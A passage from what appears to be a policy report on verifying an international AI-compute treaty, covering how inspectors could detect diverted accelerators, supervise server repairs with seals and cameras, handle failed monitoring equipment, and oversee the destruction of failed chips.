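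Even if an annual inspection had a 95 percent chance of detecting that a thousand accelerators were missing, those chips could have finished a banned training run months earlier. Baker accounts for this by multiplying the number of checks by how many times a year inspectors need to make them.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every substitute they check. That is reasonable for working accelerators with secure keys, but not for dead ones. If inspectors recognized only half of the substitutes, 30 checks of a store with 10 percent substitutes would find at least one 79 percent of the time instead of 96 percent. If they couldn't recognize any, more checks wouldn't help.

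Even imperfect checks may deter a state that needs to keep its cheating secret. Cankaya cites a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Repeated diversion of accelerators favors the verifier because the state has to escape detection every time. But the checks deter cheating only if getting caught has real consequences, which is uncertain for a powerful state.

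### Can an unusual failure rate reveal cheating?

To detect false failure reports from the total number of removals, without examining any accelerators, a verifier would need to know the true failure rate very accurately.

Suppose a cluster is expected to have 3,000 removals a year. If failures happen independently, chance would typically make the total differ from 3,000 by about 55 (the square root of 3,000). An operator who reported 300 false failures would raise the total by more than five times that amount, which would look very suspicious.

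In practice, nobody knows the honest rate that precisely. If the verifier knew it only to within 20 percent, anything from 2,400 to 3,600 removals could be honest, and the verifier couldn't detect the 300 false ones. To detect them, it would need to know the rate to within about 5 percent. Estimates for the reference cluster range from 3,000 to 9,000 a year, so current public knowledge is far too imprecise.

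Combining data from more clusters wouldn't solve this, because it reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the underlying rate. Ten such clusters would have about 30,000 removals a year, and random variation would be only about 170. But if the same 20 percent uncertainty applied to all of them, it would amount to 6,000 removals.

The rate can also change for honest reasons:

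- **A bad batch.** If a tenth of the accelerators came from a batch that failed three times as often as the rest, total failures would rise by 20 percent.
- **Heat.** If poor cooling doubled the failure rate in a fifth of the cluster, the total would also rise by 20 percent.
- **Age.** As a cluster gets older, last year's total may be a poor guide to this year's.

These are examples rather than measurements. No public study seems to measure the effects of batch, heat and age well enough for a verifier to correct for them. An operator could also start cheating on the first day of the treaty, so the verifier's baseline would include the false failures.

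Comparing clusters that use the same accelerators would help. Chips from a bad batch should fail in several clusters and have related serial numbers. False failures might show a different pattern, such as an unusual number on one technician's shift. Inspectors can use these patterns to decide where to look, but an operator who knew about the comparison could choose its false failures to resemble real ones.

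Statistics become much more useful once someone tests the removed accelerators. Suppose 5 percent of the accelerators an honest operator removes still work, in line with Google's results for its diagnosis software. An honest operator with 3,000 removals would then remove 150 working accelerators. An operator who also falsely reported 300 working accelerators as failed would remove 450 working ones out of 3,300, or nearly 14 percent. In a random sample of 200, inspectors would expect to find about 10 working accelerators in the honest case and 27 in the dishonest one, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

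The verifier would still need to know how often honest operators make mistakes, which are more common when hardware is new. A cheating operator could also leave a broken substitute for the inspectors to test, so they would again have to establish whether each chip is the one that was removed. Still, testing 200 accelerators would tell the verifier more than the total number of removals would.

Without checks on individual accelerators, failure statistics can justify an inspection when they are very unusual, for example if the failure rate suddenly doubles with no obvious cause. They can't prove that an operator cheated, and a normal failure rate is only weak evidence that it didn't.

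### Fault, mistake or cheating?

When an accelerator doesn't match its record, the cause may be a hardware fault, a clerical error or an attempt to cheat. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If an operator can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, the checks won't deter cheating. But if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false accusations could quickly destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken confidence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

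Honest mistakes would be common. Each repair might create six entries in the records: the old accelerator's removal, storage, testing and departure, and the new one's arrival and installation. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, the reference cluster would have 18 to 54 errors a year. Protective devices could add many more alarms. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts add up in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each accelerator caused one false alert every hundred years, the reference cluster would have about three a day.

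Baker acknowledges that he largely passed over the separate question of who was responsible for a missing chip. An accelerator could disappear because the host state diverted it, an employee stole it, or a carrier lost it. He suggests stronger security along the supply chain, which would make theft a less believable excuse. Any violation would also point to a specific facility or vehicle and its owner, which would give investigators somewhere to start.

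The IAEA avoids some of this difficulty. Under its standard agreements, it reports how much material is unaccounted for in each part of a facility and how accurate that figure is. It doesn't have to show that a state used the material for a weapon, and it doesn't aim to find out who was responsible. Under a chip treaty, the verifier could likewise report that 20 accelerators were unaccounted for without having to prove that anyone stole them.

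Missing chips are harder to explain away than missing nuclear material. A nuclear plant that handles powder can attribute a small discrepancy to measurement error, but chips are counted individually, so an operator missing 20 accelerators must give a specific explanation for each one. Still, balanced accounts of declared chips don't rule out undeclared chips elsewhere. Baker notes that the IAEA found undeclared nuclear material in Iran and still concluded in its next annual statement that Iran's declared material had remained in peaceful use.

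Cankaya argues that both sides should agree in advance on an inquiry that becomes more intrusive at each stage and ends by attributing the mismatch to either error or malice. The paper leaves the details open. For repairs, the inquiry might work like this:

1. On the first day, the operator and the inspectors check for typing errors and look in the places where a technician might have put the accelerator, such as a neighboring slot or the workshop.
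2. Over the next few days, nothing leaves that part of the facility while inspectors check every accelerator in the relevant servers and stores.
3. Inspectors compare the operator's log with evidence from elsewhere, including camera footage, the carrier's receipts and the vendor's records, and they interview the technicians.
4. If the accelerator is still missing, inspectors check a larger random sample across the whole cluster and the operator's other sites.
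5. By a fixed deadline, the verifier reports that it has found an innocent explanation, that it has evidence of cheating, or that the accelerator remains unaccounted for.

The last possible result departs from Cankaya's proposal, but it seems necessary, because some inquiries will never find the cause. Without it, the verifier would face pressure to accuse a state on weak evidence or accept a weak excuse.

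The deadline matters because arms-control disputes can last for years. According to Baker, the United States did not accuse Russia of a violation until about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile, possibly because the missile could not be identified as banned until later tests. If a verifier spent even a few months looking for a thousand missing accelerators, the chips could reach the MIRI draft's training limit before the search ended.

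The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could also make the later stages hard to carry out. Its Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, which are special visits to resolve a suspicion, and the council's proactive decisions require consensus, so the United States or China might be able to block an inspection of its own facilities. The steps above would work better if the treaty made them automatic within declared facilities.

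The treaty would also need to specify what happens when accelerators remain unaccounted for. It would be sensible to assume that they work and to keep a running total for each state, since small losses add up. Under the MIRI draft, the total should cause serious concern well before it passes the threshold of 16 H100s.

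## How can a repair be supervised without breaking the monitoring?

The most practical way to supervise repairs is probably to seal each server, monitor the room, let the operator's technicians do the work on camera, and have inspectors check the accelerators before and after. Nuclear inspectors already use parts of this approach, and proposals for AI treaties describe other parts. But nobody seems to have published a complete procedure or tried one in a working data center, so several of the steps below are inference.

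Cankaya's system is a good starting point because the verifier would continuously monitor who enters or leaves the data center and which devices they interact with, including during maintenance. It would also watch the perimeter and its own sensors' cabling. Inspectors would check any seals only occasionally, at random.

This monitoring would show that a technician had opened a particular server, but the verifier would also need to know what had changed inside. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes using inspectors for this. They would do most of their work when a facility first came under monitoring, then return for random checks, challenge inspections, and requests to replace failed hardware. The operator of the reference cluster would make 8 to 25 such requests a day for accelerators alone, so in practice some inspectors would have to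 stay on site. The paper says that the loss of efficiency still needs study.

Cameras could help supervise repairs. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, which inspectors would check on site, and point out that data centers already have security cameras. They treat cameras as a supplement to stronger measures, which seems right for repairs because footage can show a technician replacing an accelerator but not whether the old one still worked.

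### One supervised swap

Suppose one of the eight accelerators in a sealed server starts failing its memory tests, and a registered spare is already in the building. The swap might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The operator reports the server, slot and suspected fault, and asks to open the server | Published proposal, from Harack and colleagues; doing it the same day is inference |
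| 2. Identity check | The verifier matches all eight accelerators to the register before the server shuts down | Inference |
| 3. Entry | Cameras or guards record who comes in and which server they work on | Published proposal, from Cankaya |
| 4. Opening the seal | An inspector compares the seal with an earlier photograph, and the technician then breaks it | Precedent, from nuclear inspections |
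| 5. The work | The technician swaps the accelerator while an inspector or camera watches, and puts the old one straight into a sealed box | Published proposal, from Harack and colleagues, for the inspector; the box is inference |
| 6. Check of the new part | The inspector matches the spare to the register, and the spare attests once it has power | Inference |
| 7. Check for extras | The inspector looks for added boards, cables or radios by comparing the inside of the server with earlier photographs | Inference |
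| 8. Resealing | Once the server passes its tests, the inspector fits and photographs a new numbered seal | Precedent, from nuclear inspections |
| 9. Record | Both sides sign one entry listing the people, times, seals and accelerators | Inference |

The identity check covers all eight accelerators because the technician will be able to reach all of them. It has to happen before the shutdown, while most of them can still attest. If the faulty accelerator can no longer attest, the verifier has to rely on that accelerator's last successful check and on the seal having remained unbroken since then.

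Harack and colleagues suggest overlapping sensors, such as ordinary and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers, that could detect tampering without revealing what the chips are computing. A technician opening or pulling out a server would set off several of them. The notice in step 1 therefore needs to say where and when the work will happen, so that the verifier can expect alarms from that server and investigate any from its neighbors.

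Resealing is difficult because a server may need several repair attempts, with hours of tests after each. If the inspector fitted a permanent seal after every attempt, one fault might use up three or four. Leaving the server open during the tests would save seals, but someone would have to watch it the whole time. A temporary seal during testing seems a sensible compromise.

Inspectors may not be able to attend every swap. Attending a random tenth of them would be a weak check, because a technician who wanted to cheat could wait until no inspector was there. Choosing the sample after the repairs would be better. If inspectors reopened a random tenth of the servers repaired the day before, they would open one to three a day. If an operator hid extra hardware during 30 repairs, inspectors would have about a 96 percent chance of reopening at least one of those servers, though they would still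 have to recognize the hardware.

The spare may need more than an identity check, especially if either side suspects that someone has altered it. Harack and colleagues point out that neither side would trust the other to do demanding hardware tests in private, because whoever tested the part could also tamper with it. They propose a shared facility where both sides can examine hardware together. Testing every spare there would be a lot of work, but the inspectors could test a random sample from each delivery.

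The operator may worry that inspectors will learn how its cluster works or plant a device in it. The verifier may worry that a technician will steal a working accelerator or add a hidden connection. Letting inspectors watch without touching the equipment, and keeping the camera footage inside the building, would ease the operator's concerns without making cheating much easier.

### How nuclear inspectors handle planned openings

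Nuclear operators also have to open equipment that inspectors have sealed. A light-water reactor, the most common kind, keeps its fuel in a closed steel vessel and stops to refuel every year or two. Between refuelings, a seal can show that nobody has opened the reactor. During refueling the seal comes off, and inspectors can use cameras to monitor the reactor hall and the pool that holds the used fuel. Inspectors typically count the fuel assemblies and check their serial numbers before the operator closes the vessel.

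Repairs in a large cluster resemble refueling at a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design that takes new fuel while it is running, often daily. Having an inspector attend every time would be impractical, so the IAEA relies heavily on unattended radiation detectors and cameras that record fuel leaving the reactor. A data center could have scanners at its exits to detect accelerators. Detecting them would be harder than detecting used fuel, because an unplugged accelerator gives off no signal and looks much like other electronics on an X-ray.

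The IAEA also has electronic seals that record when someone opens and closes them. Under agreed rules, an operator can open such a seal without an inspector present, and the inspector later compares the seal's record with the camera footage. This could suit minor repairs, such as replacing a fan. The operator would open the seal at a declared time, do the work on camera, and close it again. Replacing an accelerator probably deserves closer supervision.

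If a seal breaks unexpectedly or a camera fails, the inspectors may lose continuity of knowledge. They then count the items again, check serial numbers and measure some or all of the material. For used fuel in a pool, they can look for the faint blue glow it produces. Some material, such as used fuel inside a closed storage cask, is very hard to measure again. The IAEA can monitor it with two independent systems, such as a seal and a camera, chosen so that a single fault shouldn't disable both. If one fails, the other can keep the earlier measurement valid.

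Measuring a server again would mean having every working accelerator attest, checking the labels and looking for added hardware, which is fairly easy compared with examining a storage cask. The case for two independent systems is strongest in the failed-parts store, because dead accelerators can't attest.

### How much should one seal enclose?

A small enclosure limits what a technician can reach during a repair, while a large one is easier to build and needs fewer seals. Petrie and Aarne (2025) discuss this tradeoff in the most detail, in *Part II* of a three-part study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. A flexHEG combines a small processor, which checks what an accelerator is doing, with an enclosure that protects both from tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures ranging from a single chip to a rack or more, with a whole data center mentioned as the extreme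 case.

The table applies the estimated removal rate of 3 to 9 percent a year to rooms of different sizes. The room of 10,000 is only an example.

| Sealed unit | Accelerator removals in each unit per year | Other accelerators within reach during a repair |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 0.03 to 0.09 | None |
| Tray of 4 | 0.12 to 0.36 | 3 |
| Server of 8 | 0.24 to 0.72 | 7 |
| Rack of 72 | 2 to 6 | 71 |
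| Room of 10,000 | 300 to 900 | 9,999 |

An enclosure around a single accelerator looks best for repairs because a technician could replace the whole sealed unit without opening it. But it may be the hardest to build. Petrie and Aarne note that a modern accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts, and all that heat has to pass through the enclosure. Each new model of accelerator might also need a new enclosure.

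Larger enclosures avoid some of these problems, partly because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack. But they have more surface to protect, and an attacker who gets through one can reach everything inside. They also contain more parts that can fail. A rack of 72 accelerators would lose one every two to six months, and each repair would put the other 71 within the technician's reach.

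Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody opened an enclosure after closing it. They suggest including more accelerators than the system needs, so that it keeps working after a few failures, as solid-state drives do with bad memory. This could work for a year or so. But at the estimated failure rates, a rack of 72 accelerators that stayed closed for four years would lose 8 to 23 of them, so the operator would have to buy a lot of spare capacity in advance. Petrie and Aarne expect spare capacity to be simpler in Nvidia's NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs, where one failed chip complicates the routing of data.

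Harack and colleagues discuss a similar choice for pods, which are units of dozens to hundreds of accelerators. A pod's hardware might be able to prove that a dead accelerator was switched off, so the accelerator could stay in place for a while. They think an inspector would have to oversee a quick replacement, because opening the pod unsupervised would put the verification at risk.

Harack and colleagues also consider data centers in shipping containers for military users who want to keep their locations secret. Both sides would verify the hardware at a shared facility before the user took the sealed container away. If something broke, the user would have to leave it broken or bring the whole container back, so Harack and colleagues suggest planning for a certain number of failures and including some spare capacity. A container of 1,000 accelerators would lose 30 to 90 a year at the reference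 cluster's rates, so this approach is probably practical only for users who value secrecy more than efficiency.

If the verifier sealed only the room, technicians could work inside without breaking a seal. But the verifier would have to check every person, toolbox and delivery going through the door, and be confident that there was no other way out. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. That would be much easier in a new data center than in an old one.

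A room seal would also do little to stop technicians from changing the connections inside. Cankaya's system depends on recording the traffic that leaves a group of servers, so a hidden cable or radio could defeat it. That group could be a pod of a few hundred accelerators for running finished models, but it might have to be the whole cluster for training, because the accelerators exchange so much data. A technician who opened one server could then affect the monitoring of thousands of accelerators.

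For clusters of ordinary servers, sealing each server inside a monitored room seems the best compromise. A repair would expose the seven other accelerators in the same server instead of thousands, and the cameras and door checks would still work if a seal failed. Rack-scale machines could have a seal on each tray. The operator could open the seals less often by keeping fans, power supplies and pumps outside them. Petrie and Aarne describe a cooling design that would help, in which liquid circulates in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passes its heat to a separate loop outside.

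### Should tampering destroy the chip?

Some enclosures only show that someone has opened them, while others disable the accelerator when opened. Petrie and Aarne say the first kind is enough if the goal is to check what a state has done. The second kind becomes useful if states also want a guarantee about the future. For example, a state that openly left the treaty and tried to remove the controls from its chips would gain little if the accelerators disabled themselves first.

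The enclosure could detect a break-in with a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if it is cut. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, voltage changes or sudden temperature changes. A battery would keep the sensors working without outside power. To destroy the accelerator, the device could discharge stored electricity into it, permanently change tiny circuits in the chip, or ignite a small amount of reactive material on its surface. Changing the circuits would have to be part of the chip's original design, and using reactive material is more experimental.

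An honest technician opening this kind of enclosure would look just like an attacker. This might not matter much if the enclosure holds a single accelerator, because the technician would replace the whole unit anyway. But if it holds a whole server, one repair could destroy seven good accelerators.

The two sides could agree on a way to pause the tamper response during repairs. Petrie and Aarne propose that changes to a flexHEG's rules should need approval from several parties. A repair could work the same way, with the operator and verifier each entering a code that is valid for one server for a few hours. Applying the approval process to repairs is an inference from their design. It would create a serious weakness, because anyone who stole or forged both codes could open enclosures at will. The verifier could also hold up repairs by refusing to enter its code.

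A gentler response would be to erase the secret keys that an accelerator uses to identify itself. The hardware would survive, but it couldn't attest again until both sides had inspected it and given it new keys. For honest repairs this is much better than destruction, but a state leaving the treaty might not care whether its chips could attest. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an accelerator could also need the erased keys to decrypt its software. However, a sophisticated state might be able to unlock all its chips by obtaining a working copy of that software just once.

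False triggers are another problem. Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms as a design goal but don't give a target rate. If each server enclosure in the reference cluster triggered by mistake once every thousand years on average, the 12,500 servers would have about 12 false triggers a year, destroying 100 accelerators worth about $3 million in total. At one false trigger per enclosure per century, the annual loss would be 1,000 accelerators worth $31 million.

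If each enclosure had the same false-trigger rate, the average loss would be the same for racks as for servers, because rackenclosures would trigger less often in total but destroy more accelerators each time. False triggers with a shared cause would be much worse. If a cooling failure heated hundreds of racks at once, sensors designed to detect sudden temperature changes might disable all of them. A saboteur could try to cause this.

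Reducing false triggers could make the enclosure less secure. Petrie and Aarne suggest many sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't stop it by disabling one. But with more sensors, it's more likely that one will malfunction and cause a false trigger. Requiring several sensors to agree would reduce false triggers, though it would give an attacker more time.

A destructive response could also help an operator cheat. The operator could trigger it in a server full of substitute accelerators and report an accident, leaving inspectors with only dead hardware to identify.

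This makes a destructive response a poor choice for the first version of a treaty. Petrie and Aarne also put tamper evidence first in their development plan. They think adapting existing methods to data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that something usable would be ready in one to three years. The project would include access rules to prevent anyone from using maintenance to disguise tampering, and outside experts would try to defeat the resulting methods.

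That testing is important because current enclosures may not be good enough. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best ones, although nobody knows the cost per device. They also mention reports that some older nuclear seals can be defeated. Defeating the protections on a large share of a cluster without anyone noticing would be harder, which is another reason to use cameras as well as seals.

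### Who should do the work?

The operator's staff are the obvious choice to make repairs because they know the equipment and can start quickly. The host state could order them to cheat, but it would have to involve more people each time. Baker and colleagues count data-center maintenance staff among the people who might report a violation. They suggest regular in-person contact between employees and the verifier, along with anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Supervised repairs would bring technicians and inspectors together every day, but technicians are unlikely to speak freely in front of their colleagues, so private interviews on agreed subjects would work better.

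A joint team could make it harder for either side to cheat, but it would also make the cause of an accident harder to establish. If a server failed a week after a foreign inspector had handled it, the operator might suspect sabotage. It therefore seems better for the operator's technicians to do the physical work while inspectors watch. Cankaya adds that the operator could require inspection teams to include people of different backgrounds, who would watch each other. This would make it harder for one government to use the whole team for spying.

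Vendors have the most expertise, and companies such as Nvidia already restrict who may remove accelerators from their servers. A vendor's technician also has less reason than the operator's to help hide a diversion. But the leading vendor is American, so China might object to its staff working in Chinese clusters, and the United States might likewise object to Chinese vendors. The vendor could still train the operator's staff and supply photographs of the inside of a normal server.

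Robots could make repairs easier to monitor. A robot that could carry only one accelerator at a time, along a fixed route, would leave a clear record, and any unusual movement would stand out. But the two sides would have to trust the robot's software, and people would still have to do the difficult repairs. Replacing maintenance workers with robots would also remove some of the last potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken checks that rely on personnel, but they mention data-center maintenance as work where people may remain.

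### When the monitoring equipment fails

The verifier's equipment will also break, and more equipment means more failures. Baker and colleagues say that precise monitoring might need a sensor or network tap (a device that copies or records traffic) for every accelerator, although one per rack could be enough if the verifier accepted larger errors. If 2 percent of these devices failed each year, the reference cluster would have about five failures a day with one device per accelerator, or one every two weeks with one device per rack of 72. The 2 percent figure is only illustrative, because nobody has built this equipment yet and its failure rate is unknown.

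The verifier first has to notice that a device has failed. To protect the operator's secrets, Cankaya's sensors for suspicious radio signals and sounds would send the verifier only alarms, so the verifier couldn't tell a broken sensor from one that had detected nothing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could regularly send a message confirming that it is working normally, and the same would work for sensors. A missing message would prompt someone to check the device, but it shouldn't count as proof of tampering, because Harack and colleagues warn that AI chips often develop faults or die.

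Duplicate equipment can cover most failures. If each of two cameras is down 1 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. In practice they may share a power supply, a network switch or a software bug, so they should have separate power and come from different makers. Cankaya proposes building network taps from several processors that come from different supply chains and check each other's results. How to install the taps and power them securely is still an open question.

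When two network monitors disagree, it may be unclear which one is wrong. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could supply one monitor and a trusted outside party a third, with everyone alerted automatically if the records didn't match. If two of the three agreed, investigators would know to check the third first, though the two that agreed could both be wrong if they shared a flaw.

Replacing a broken monitor is a sensitive repair. The operator may fear that the new device contains a spying tool, and the verifier may fear that the operator has altered it. Cankaya suggests that if the optical parts that control the flow of data must be taken to a laboratory to be checked properly, they should be hot-swappable (replaceable without shutting the system down). Hot-swapping would also make ordinary failures easier to handle. The two sides could keep several identical monitors in a jointly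 sealed store. When a monitor in use broke, the operator could pick two from the store at random, one to install and one to take apart. This last step is inference, but it would make tampering with even a few monitors risky for the verifier.

The flexHEG design complicates these failures because the monitor could be part of the server. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is a promising place for the processor that checks the accelerator's work. Network cards also fail, and Nvidia currently lets customers replace them in its DGX servers. Under a treaty, this routine repair would replace the verifier's own equipment, so it would need the full supervised procedure.

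The treaty should also specify in advance what happens if the monitoring stops. The responses below are inferences from the nuclear practice of remeasuring only what the remaining evidence can't cover.

| What fails | What still covers the gap | Possible agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| One of two cameras in an aisle | The other camera and the server seals | Repairs continue, and the two sides replace the camera by a deadline |
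| Both cameras in an aisle | The server seals and door checks | Nobody opens a server there until a camera works again, and inspectors then check the seals |
| One server's seal | The cameras | Inspectors review the footage and reseal the server if nobody touched it |
| Cameras and server seals together | The door checks | Inspectors identify every accelerator in the affected servers and look for added hardware |
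| One of two network taps | The other tap | The connection stays open while the two sides replace the tap |
| Both taps on a connection | Nothing that records the traffic | The operator closes the connection until one tap works again |
| Cameras, server seals and door checks together | Nothing | Inspectors recount the whole room |

The strictest responses could interrupt training, so the verifier might disable its own equipment to slow a rival down. The operator might do the same to create a gap in the monitoring. Cankaya discusses a related problem, in which the verifier's equipment fails on purpose because each failure can leak one bit of information. The proposed solution is to agree on a normal fault rate and treat only a higher rate as suspicious. A similar limit on camera and sensor failures would be useful, but each room would need its own limit in addition to the one for the whole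 facility. Otherwise an operator could use up the year's allowance in the one room where it wanted to remove accelerators.

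## What should happen to chips that have failed?

The safest default is for the operator to destroy failed accelerators on site while inspectors watch, and to send out only those that the vendor can repair or needs to study. The verifier can stop tracking an accelerator only once it has been destroyed. This default is expensive, mainly because the operator may give up a warranty exchange.

### The rule in the MIRI draft

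The most explicit published rule is Article V(7) of the draft by Scher and colleagues. Their notes on the article don't explain paragraph 7, so the reasons given here are inferences.

Under Article V(7), broken, defective and surplus chips count as functional until the Coalition Technical Body certifies their destruction. Without this rule, an operator could shrink its declared stock just by reporting failures. Covering surplus chips matters too, because an operator that replaces an old cluster may have 100,000 accelerators to dispose of, most of them still working.

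The draft treaty bars states from destroying chips without oversight. Otherwise, an operator could explain a missing accelerator by claiming to have shredded it, and nobody could check. Proof of destruction would also help the verifier judge how many new chips a state needs. The draft lets the Executive Council cap yearly chip production at a level that allows for replacing aging chips and for modest growth, so a state might exaggerate its losses to get a larger share.

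The draft also prohibits the salvage or resale of components unless the Technical Body authorizes it. A failed accelerator can contain working memory, and although the draft would monitor new high-bandwidth memory from the factory onward, anyone who recovered memory stacks from scrap would have a supply outside that monitoring. The rule could also block legitimate repairs that use second-hand parts, so workshops that do them would need standing permission.

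Scher and colleagues leave the details to a future annex. It would have to list the approved methods and explain how inspectors identify each chip and what happens if they can't. It would also have to define "rendering permanently inoperable", which the draft accepts as an alternative to destruction.

Elimination can stall if a treaty has no procedure for it. START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had no procedure for eliminating heavy bombers without tail sections. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis* published by the Federation of American Scientists, neither side could eliminate such a bomber until a joint commission agreed on how. If an AI treaty took effect without its annex on elimination procedures, the reference cluster would add 250 to 750 failed accelerators to its store every month, and all of them would still count as functional.

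### Where could a failed accelerator go?

The table compares four routes. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tried any of these routes under an AI treaty.

| Route | Diversion risk | Cost of supervision | Delay | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage on site | Low at first, but grows with the stock | Low | None, if the operator already has a replacement | High, unless the accelerator eventually goes for repair |
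| Supervised destruction on site | Lowest | Moderate | Up to a week, if inspectors hold weekly sessions | Highest |
| Sealed return to the vendor | Highest | High, with inspectors at both ends | Often more than a week each way | Low |
| Monitored regional repair center | Moderate | High, but several clusters can share it | Days or weeks | Low |

Failed chips could be stored under rules like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. According to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, states had to prevent any movement of chemical weapons out of storage except for destruction. Staff could do routine maintenance under monitoring, but they could not replace the chemical or the body of a weapon. Under a similar rule for failed chips, technicians would be allowed to maintain the storage room but not to repair anything in it.

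Storing removed chips creates a growing stock that a host state could take if it left the treaty. After a year, the reference cluster's store would contain 3,000 to 9,000 accelerators, perhaps a few hundred of them still working.

A sealed return would preserve most of the value. An inspector would test and identify the accelerator, put a numbered seal on its box, and record the shipment. A second inspector at the destination would check the seal and the accelerator and send a receipt. The accelerator would stay on the sender's register until the receipt arrived, so a loss on the way would show up as a missing receipt.

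Published proposals already include parts of this. Scher and Thiergart suggest that companies document every transfer and period of storage along the chip supply chain. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a directory of who owns each chip. Owners would have to update it when they resell or damage a chip, and inspectors would check it by random sampling. For international transfers, the MIRI draft requires the sending and receiving states to coordinate with the Technical Body on the route, custody and receipt.

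Nvidia pays for shipping in both directions only if the customer uses an approved carrier and the goods are cleared for export, so an operator whose shipment was waiting for the verifier's approval might have to pay the shipping costs. The shipments would also be tempting targets, because a weekly one from the reference cluster would contain 56 to 175 accelerators, several times the draft's threshold of 16 H100s.

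A regional repair center would shorten the journey and let one team of inspectors serve several clusters. It would also bring together failed accelerators, spare parts and people who know how to fix them. If a center served ten clusters like the reference cluster and kept each accelerator for a month, it would hold about 2,500 to 7,500 of them at a time.

Inspectors could watch the exits, as they did at some former missile factories under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. That treaty allowed them to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. An accelerator is much harder to catch because it fits in a backpack, so inspectors would have to check people and small packages too.

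A sensible combination would be to hold failed chips in sealed storage for a few days or weeks, destroy those the vendor doesn't want, and send the rest to a monitored center. Sealed returns to ordinary repair depots could come later, once the verifier had enough experience to trust the receipts.

### What does destruction cost?

An operator that destroys a failed accelerator may have to pay for its replacement, because Nvidia normally bills customers who don't return the old part. Paying for every replacement would cost the reference cluster's operator $94 million to $281 million a year at about $31,000 per H100, or 3 to 9 percent of what all the cluster's accelerators cost. Destroying failed accelerators should add less than this, because the operator would have to pay to replace those out of warranty anyway, and a large customer can negotiate.

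A treaty could avoid most of this cost to operators by requiring vendors to accept a destruction certificate instead of the old part, but vendors would then lose the chance to repair and reuse it. Suppose half of the failed accelerators were repairable for $2,800 each, the top price that one Shenzhen workshop gave Reuters. Destroying all the failed accelerators would waste about $14,000 for each one, or $43 million to $128 million a year for the reference cluster. This estimate is probably too high, since it values a repaired accelerator as if it were new. The certificate should include test results, because a customer could otherwise destroy a healthy old accelerator to get a new one.

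The vendor would also lose evidence about why its products fail. This would hurt the verifier too, because undiagnosed defects lead to more failures and so more repairs to supervise. A small exemption for failure analysis could solve much of this problem. If one defect caused a tenth of all failures, a vendor that examined 60 randomly chosen failed accelerators would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least three examples of it. Sixty would be enough for all the clusters using that model combined.

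A sample that size wouldn't help much with rare defects. For a defect behind one failure in a thousand, the vendor would need about 6,300 accelerators for the same chance of including one. The vendor would do better to choose the sample from error logs and symptoms, and to run electrical tests on site before the others are shredded. The verifier should approve the final selection so that the operator can't use the exemption to get particular accelerators out.

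Sixty H100s are still nearly four times the draft's threshold, so the exemption should only postpone destruction. START I similarly let a state test a mobile missile on the ground, or remove sections of its fuel for testing, but required it to notify the other side and then eliminate the remains by the normal procedure. A vendor's laboratory could cut an accelerator open while keeping it on the register, then hand over the pieces.

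### What counts as destroyed?

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines destruction as an "essentially irreversible" process that leaves the weapon unusable. States can choose their own methods, except for dumping the weapons in water, burying them or burning them in open pits, but they must do the work at designated facilities. Under an equivalent standard, an accelerator would count as destroyed when nobody could repair it or recover a processor or memory stack from it.

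The memory makes failed chips harder to destroy. An H100 has a processor roughly three centimeters across, with five functioning memory stacks beside it, each about a centimeter across. Drilling through the processor would disable the accelerator but could leave all five stacks intact for a capable state to recover.

There seems to be no public standard for destroying AI accelerators, so the table is based on how they are built.

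| Method | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High voltage | Burns out circuits | The accelerator looks intact, and some of the memory may survive |
| Drilling or punching | Breaks the processor | Easy to miss a memory stack |
| Cutting | Splits the processor and stacks | Needs several well-placed cuts |
| Shredding or grinding | Breaks everything into fragments | Nobody can identify the accelerator afterward |
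| Melting | Destroys the package and lets a recycler recover metal | Usually requires shipping it to a furnace |

Shredding looks best for routine use, provided that the fragments are much smaller than a memory stack. A shredder that produced five-centimeter strips could leave whole stacks intact. Cutting is a reasonable backup. On an H100, the stacks sit in rows on two sides of the processor, so about three parallel cuts would go through the processor and every stack.

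One shredder could handle routine failures, since the 56 to 175 accelerators that fail in a week would take 5 to 15 hours at five minutes each. If the whole cluster were retired, one shredder working eight hours a day would need nearly three years to destroy all 100,000 accelerators. The treaty would therefore need more shredders, or rules that let operators keep using old accelerators under monitoring.

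Destruction programs can also run late. The convention set a ten-year deadline for destroying chemical weapons, which could be extended to 15 years at most. The last declared stockpile was not destroyed until July 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect. Still, states did destroy everything they had declared. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, eight states destroyed 72,304 metric tons of declared chemical agents.

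### How can an inspector confirm what was destroyed?

Inspectors have to identify an accelerator before its destruction, because a pile of fragments has no serial number. START I followed the same order for missiles launched from trucks and railcars. The treaty's protocol, which FAS also publishes, set out these steps:

1. Before the inspectors arrived, the owner could take the missile apart, empty out its fuel and remove its guidance electronics.
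2. The inspectors confirmed the type and number of missiles and read each one's unique identifier.
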